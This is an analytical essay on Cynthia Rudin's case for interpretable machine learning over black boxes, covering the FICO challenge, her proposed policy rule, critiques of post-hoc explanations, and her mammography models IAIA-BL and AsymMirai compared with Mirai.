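In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released loan records and invited researchers to build a black box from them and explain how it worked. Rudin's team looked at the data and decided a black box was unnecessary. "So what we did was we completely violated the rules," she said on Rate of Change. The team submitted a model that anyone could inspect in full through a web page.

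By her account, the organisers had trouble evaluating the entries. In the summer of 2019 they wrote to say that the team would receive the FICO Recognition Prize, an award separate from first place. In the 2024 comparison behind her later keynotes, an interpretable two-layer model was at least as accurate on FICO's records as the black boxes.

Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin turned the story into an article, *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, in which they asked whether people outside the competition also use black boxes when they don't need them. This is the article discussed on Data Skeptic.

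*Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), a post on the data blog Skeptric, calls the article "hyperbolic". It points out that interpretable models rarely win open machine learning competitions and "didn't even win" this one. Most of the research Rudin cites is also her own, and the blogger could not tell how strong the rival models were.

The jibe about not winning is unfair, since the judges were assessing explanations as well as accuracy. The rest of the criticism has some merit. FICO's data is a single noisy table, the kind on which simple models should do well, and Rudin's statement on Rate of Change that her group had "never found an application where we really needed a black box" covers only the problems her group chose to work on. The blogger preferred the advice in one of her tutorials, which doesn't depend on a general claim about black boxes: try several methods, and if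 they perform similarly, use the simplest or most meaningful model.

### The policy rule

On Rate of Change, Rudin said she wanted a system in which nobody uses a black box for a high-stakes decision "unless there is no equally accurate, interpretable model". She had offered this in her paper of the same year as a possible mandate for "certain" high-stakes decisions. Sellers would have to show that no transparent model could do the job, and selling a black box when a transparent model would do might count as false advertising. She admitted that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

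It is hard to prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists. If none is known, it may be that nobody with the right skills has looked. A regulator would also have to decide how close two models' accuracy must be to count as equal, and whose data to test them on. Rudin's paper contains a milder proposal that avoids most of these problems. Anyone who introduced a black box would also have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This would force companies to try those methods, and customers could judge whether the difference in accuracy was worth having.

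Rudin has since repeated the principle to other audiences. IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, written for analytics professionals, repeats the rule in almost the same words. In 2021 she told a consumer-finance audience at the Philadelphia Fed that anyone who uses a black box is assuming, among other things, that the data are trustworthy and that staff have entered them correctly. By August 2026 she had stated a clearer exception to the rule. She told AIhub that black boxes are acceptable where errors matter little, and also where a person can check and correct the output, as when software outlines the organs in a medical scan. Such an outline can matter a great deal to the patient, so her test now considers whether someone can verify the result as well as how much is at stake.

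She has also consistently said that companies prefer secrecy because nobody can charge much for a three-line rule. Companies are paid for complicated scores while prisoners suffer from the mistakes, and Rudin compares this with the agencies that rated mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. She told Gulan, a Kurdish magazine, that sellers of medical black boxes sometimes exaggerate their results. One model seemed nearly perfect at predicting whether embryos would implant, but its test data included many easy cases that needed no AI. In 2026 she told AIhub that interpretable models are harder to sell and that vendors will keep using black boxes to obscure their technology.

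Companies can reply that people will game a formula once they know it. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises their credit score has become a better borrower. People can hardly game the Florida rule, because nobody can change their age or past.

Rudin proposes paying a lump sum for a model and then publishing it, or asking universities and charities for one, since they would "give it away for free". That would provide the formula, but a county that buys COMPAS also gets training and a needs assessment, and somebody would have to keep a free model up to date. It may be simpler for the company to disclose COMPAS, which Rudin thinks would then count as interpretable. In 2020 she and her colleagues welcomed news that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

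The podcast's most urgent warning was about California, which Rudin said was moving to a system without bail in which an algorithm, possibly COMPAS, would make the decisions. The law, Senate Bill 10, would have mandated risk assessment tools for decisions about detention before trial, according to the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. COMPAS's maker designed a different product for the bill in 2018, the California Pretrial Assessment, according to a 2019 fact sheet from Stanford Law School. It used a point scoring system, which is the kind of model Rudin favours. By the time the podcast came out, opponents had suspended the law by forcing a referendum. California's voters rejected it in November 2020 by about 56% to 44%, and it never took effect.

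## Press profiles and interviews since the 2022 award: explanations, medical images and language models

In *‘It means everything’*, a report on her Squirrel AI Award in the student newspaper The Duke Chronicle, Rudin says that for years she felt nobody was listening to these arguments, and that winning made her realise things had changed. AAAI announced the award in 2021 and held the ceremony in 2022, so reports give either year. The citation in AAAI's announcement praises her research and advocacy, and also praises her as a role model for other researchers.

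The comparison with the Nobel Prize began when Yolanda Gil, who chaired the awards committee, said that only prizes such as the Nobel and the Turing Award, computer science's best-known honour, also paid about $1 million. In the same announcement, Rudin spoke of a "Nobel Prize" for AI that helps society. A month later, when the prize was in its second year, Resoundingly Human (2021), an INFORMS podcast, called it "an honor considered to be the New Nobel Prize", without attributing that view to anyone.

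In the announcement, Rudin also made a broad version of her main claim. She said her group had been showing that interpretability does not reduce accuracy in high-stakes applications, including medical imaging, as long as the models are carefully optimised. This extends the claim well beyond loan and arrest records, because a mammogram is raw data.

### Why Rudin says explanations "have to be wrong"

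The fullest later interview is Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, from April 2023. In it, Rudin repeats the argument from *Stop Explaining* that an explanation that was always right could replace the black box, so explanations must sometimes be wrong. Suppose a bank uses a short list of rules to explain a black box's loan decisions. Rules that match the black box 90% of the time are wrong about one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether the rules are wrong about them.

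This objection applies to any explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. It even slightly understates the problem, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons, one relying on income and the other on postcode.

But Rudin also mentions methods that identify the variables that mattered for a single prediction, and she then says that explanations in general have to be wrong. That doesn't follow, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "Your missed payments counted most against you" may be true of one applicant, even though no bank could make its lending decisions with that sentence alone.

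The best reply from the other side is a 2017 proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell to tell people what would have changed the decision, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £5,000 more. The bank can check this by running the black box again with the higher income. Rudin objected in *Stop Explaining* that the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for the applicant to make. That is a fair complaint about the statement's usefulness, but the statement is still true. I think a more serious weakness is that it may never mention the variable the bank has recorded wrongly.

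Rudin has other objections that don't depend on the replacement argument. In *What the 2021 $1M Squirrel AI Award Winner Wants You To Know* (2022), an episode of the podcast Experiencing Data, she said that explanations often mislead people and lend authority to black boxes that ought to be replaced. Both claims are about how explanations work in practice, and researchers would have to test them one method at a time.

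In *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, Guillaud (2026) approvingly quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who credits Rudin with showing that explaining a black box is impossible by definition, since an explanation that is sometimes false can't be trusted. But people trust many accounts that are sometimes false, including their doctors'. Whether an explanation can be trusted depends on how often it is wrong and whether anyone can tell when.

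### Networks that compare cases

Rudin began working on medical images partly because her father, a medical physicist, told her that AI was taking over radiology conferences. Her student Alina Barnett then got the group working on mammography. According to Quanta Magazine, by 2023 US regulators had authorised at least 581 AI models for medical use, nearly 400 of them to help radiologists find abnormalities.

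Her group's answer was a neural network that reasons from past cases. Rudin compares it to the television doctor Gregory House, who recognises a patient's heart condition because he saw it in someone else 20 years earlier. The network is still very complex, but it has to reach its conclusion by matching parts of a new image to parts of old ones, which it can display.

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, describe the version for mammograms. It classifies the edge of a lump, which radiologists use as a clue to cancer. A spiculated edge has spikes and is a bad sign, a circumscribed edge is sharply defined and usually harmless, and an indistinct edge is blurred. The network turns the image into a grid of 196 patches, each described by 512 numbers, and compares every patch with 11 prototypes, which are patches from training images. If *d* is the squared distance between a patch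 and a prototype, their similarity is

*s* = log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + *ε*))

where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 10 gives about 0.1. For each prototype, the network averages the nine best matches, and it combines these averages into a score for each type of edge. A last step estimates the risk of cancer from those three scores alone:

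malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

A radiologist can therefore see which old cases the network matched, where it found the match and how much each type of edge counted.

The group's first attempt used ProtoPNet, an earlier network of this kind that had worked well on photographs of birds. It was also accurate on mammograms, but it matched the wrong parts of the image, which the researchers could see because the network displays its matches. A radiologist then marked the relevant edges on 30 images, and the researchers penalised the network during training for matching anything outside the marks.

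### How accurate the mammography network was

The data consisted of 1,136 images of lumps from 484 patients at Duke. The researchers left out 620, mostly because other tissue obscured the edge of the lump, and tested the network on 78 of the rest. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the condition than to a random case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

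| | Type of edge | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 0.84 |
| Black box network (VGG-16) | 0.947 | 0.87 |
| Duke radiologists | – | 0.91 |

The two networks tied on edges. The comparison favoured the black box, because the researchers kept whichever of its training stages had scored best on the test images. IAIA-BL did slightly worse on cancer. That test had only 75 cases, and IAIA-BL's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 0.94, so the shortfall could be due to chance or could be larger than it looks. The paper's abstract claims no loss only for edges. Later that year, Rudin claimed "no loss" for medical imaging without that restriction.

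Barnett and colleagues think reasons would help more than a slightly better score. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any lump with more than a 2% chance of being cancer, so an unexplained score of 5% or 95% leads to the same decision. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test whether radiologists make better decisions with the network's help, which they left to later work.

The researchers also measured which parts of the image most influenced each network. For IAIA-BL, 94% of the most influential area lay within the lump, compared with roughly half for the black box, and they conclude that the black box freely used irrelevant tissue. But the black box's figures come from heat maps that an explanation method produced afterwards, and the researchers themselves warn that such maps may not match what a network does. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the black box unless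 the maps are reliable enough to support that conclusion, which would mean that explanations of black boxes are sometimes useful.

On Experiencing Data, Rudin went beyond claiming "no loss" in accuracy and said the supposed trade-off with interpretability is "actually reversed", because people can fix a model they understand. The repair of ProtoPNet is a good example. The repaired version, IAIA-BL, scored 0.951 on edges, compared with 0.911 for the original. However, the researchers attribute much of the gain to averaging nine matches instead of using only the best one, a technical change that didn't depend on anyone understanding the model.

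### When two patches only look alike to the network

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, question whether a ProtoPNet's matches make sense to people. If they do, patches that the network rates as similar should look similar to people, and vice versa. The researchers trained ProtoPNets on bird photographs and found exceptions in both directions.

In one experiment, researchers changed a photograph of a bird so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. Before the change, the network correctly matched the bird's head to the head of another bird. Afterward, it matched the prototype of a head more strongly to the bird's stomach, though it still named the right species.

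The other experiment is more worrying for medicine, because the problem can arise without tampering. Before training, the researchers heavily compressed the photographs of half the species, as might happen when images come from different sources. The network learned to use the faint traces of compression as a clue. When the researchers showed it uncompressed versions of the same test photographs, the similarity scores fell sharply. Anyone viewing the displayed matches would have seen two similar birds and no hint that compression was involved.

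Hoffmann and colleagues did not test IAIA-BL. Its penalty for looking outside the lump should help with some false clues, but a scanner or file format also leaves traces inside the lump. A radiologist can therefore see which patches the network matched but may have to guess which similarity the match was based on. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They were able to make the networks more robust, but this reduced accuracy somewhat.

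This weakens Rudin's contrast between explanations that must be wrong and networks that show their real reasoning. The displayed match is part of the network's calculation, which isn't guaranteed with a heat map, but a person can still misread the match.

### Mirai and the difference between two breasts

Rudin's later talks and interviews feature a different mammography project. Mirai is a black-box model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a screening mammogram. It was developed at MIT by the group of Regina Barzilay, who had won the first Squirrel AI Award. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett et al., 2024), a paper Rudin co-wrote in the journal *Radiology*, investigates what Mirai bases its estimates on.

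The researchers found the first clue by accident. Mirai requires images of both breasts, but some public datasets had images of only one, so the researchers used a mirror image for the other. Mirai rated all these patients as low risk. The researchers then mirrored images from complete examinations and got low scores again, even for patients with visible lumps that needed attention. Mirai was evidently basing its scores on differences between the left and right breast.

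They built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around that idea. It keeps the first part of Mirai, a neural network that turns each image into a grid of features, and drops the rest. It then subtracts one breast's features from the other's and finds the small window where the difference is largest. The risk score is the average of the largest differences from two camera angles. A doctor can see the window drawn on the mammogram, but not what the network found different there.

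| Years ahead | AUC of AsymMirai | AUC of Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Donnelly and colleagues say the two models performed similarly and point out that the confidence intervals overlap. But both models scored the same patients, and a direct comparison shows a statistically significant difference at every horizon. At five years, AsymMirai loses about a quarter of Mirai's advantage over guessing. That is consistent with "nearly as well", the phrase in INFORMS's report of the April 2026 keynote, but not with the claim of no loss. It is also inconsistent with what Rudin told Gulan, that interpretable models had done as well as black boxes or better in every application she had studied, including mammography.

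Future cancer is a noisy outcome, so the gap should be smaller under Rudin's theory. It may be larger because Mirai was trained on mammograms from 56,786 patients, and noise limits complex models less when there is that much data.

The paper reports a much better three-year AUC, 0.92, among 183 patients for whom AsymMirai picked out nearly the same spot in successive examinations. I wouldn't rely on this figure, because the researchers found that most such patients were at low risk, and only five in the wider group of 549 developed cancer.

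Both models were also less accurate for African American patients. At three years, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.63 for them and 0.73 for white patients, and Mirai's was 0.69 and 0.77. The researchers trace AsymMirai's problem to the part it took from Mirai, whose training data included few African American patients. Rudin's team detected the unequal accuracy in Mirai, a black box, by scoring it separately for each group, although she told Gulan that nobody can properly detect bias unless a model is interpretable. An interpretable model may well help with finding the cause, which is harder.

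In August 2026 she told AIhub that her group had found "a new imaging marker", and INFORMS calls the signal previously unrecognised, but both descriptions overstate its novelty. An older study, *Breast asymmetry and predisposition to breast cancer*, had found a larger difference in volume between the breasts of women who later developed cancer, on average more than six years after the mammogram. Donnelly and colleagues themselves cite work from 2013 that predicted cancer from differences between the two breasts. They added evidence that small, local differences account for much of the output of Mirai, a leading black-box model. AsymMirai's scores explain about half the variation in Mirai's.

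This is a very good partial explanation of a black box. It was accurate in what it covered, the researchers admitted that it didn't cover everything, and it led to a model people can inspect. If explanations had to be wrong, the project could hardly have started.

Other researchers have since used the finding in more complicated models. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) builds the left–right comparison into a network that also tracks changes between screenings. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) reports higher AUCs than Mirai and AsymMirai on two datasets, at all five horizons.

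Rudin's general message has hardly changed. On 28 May 2026 the Association for Computing Machinery released an episode of its podcast ACM ByteCast in which, according to the show notes, she countered the "myth" that AI must sacrifice performance for transparency. She drew on her work with neurologists and with the police in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for whom her group built a model that links crimes by the same offender. She is right that transparency does not always reduce performance, though with Mirai it has so far reduced it slightly.

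### Language models

Rudin used to run a computer poetry team at Duke that worked with GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The model was so bad at putting words together that the team had to force it into templates. ChatGPT could rhyme without help, and it changed Rudin's mind about interpretability, which now seemed necessary even for low-stakes uses. She told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that people would find large language and image models harder to control without it, which could help dangerous misinformation spread faster.

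In the same interview, she made an exception for one low-stakes use, advertising, where she said interpretability wasn't worth the effort. She seems to worry that one general model serves millions of people for many purposes, so the total harm can be large even when each answer matters little.

In 2021 Rudin and her co-authors listed ten open problems in interpretable AI, including how to make separate parts of a neural network stand for separate concepts, but none was specifically about language models. She told Gulan that the field has no definition of interpretability for systems like ChatGPT, and compared them to a smoothie in which nobody can tell where any ingredient went. In August 2026 she gave AIhub a similar answer, saying that nobody knows how to make these models interpretable because nobody knows what that would mean.

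Other researchers study language models after training to try to work out what individual neurons or groups of neurons do. Rudin aims to constrain a model beforehand so that the person affected can follow each decision. Knowing what most neurons do would not by itself let a patient follow how thousands of them produced one answer. But Rudin's replacement argument doesn't apply to this research, which describes parts of the model itself rather than replacing it with a second model.

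### Where Rudin accepts a black box

Rudin told AIhub in August 2026 that she makes exceptions for uses where mistakes matter little and for output that a person can check and correct. Neither exception covers Mirai, because a wrong estimate of cancer risk matters a great deal and no doctor can tell from a mammogram whether a five-year risk is correct.

Her older policy rule leads to a different conclusion. It would allow a black box for a high-stakes decision if no interpretable model is equally accurate, and by her own team's figures Mirai is more accurate than AsymMirai. A hospital could keep using Mirai unless it decided that seeing the suspicious spot justified losing about 0.05 of AUC. The wording she gave Gulan, that a black box should need "a compelling reason", allows more scope for that judgement. The older rule would even more readily allow a language model for any task where there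 is no interpretable alternative.
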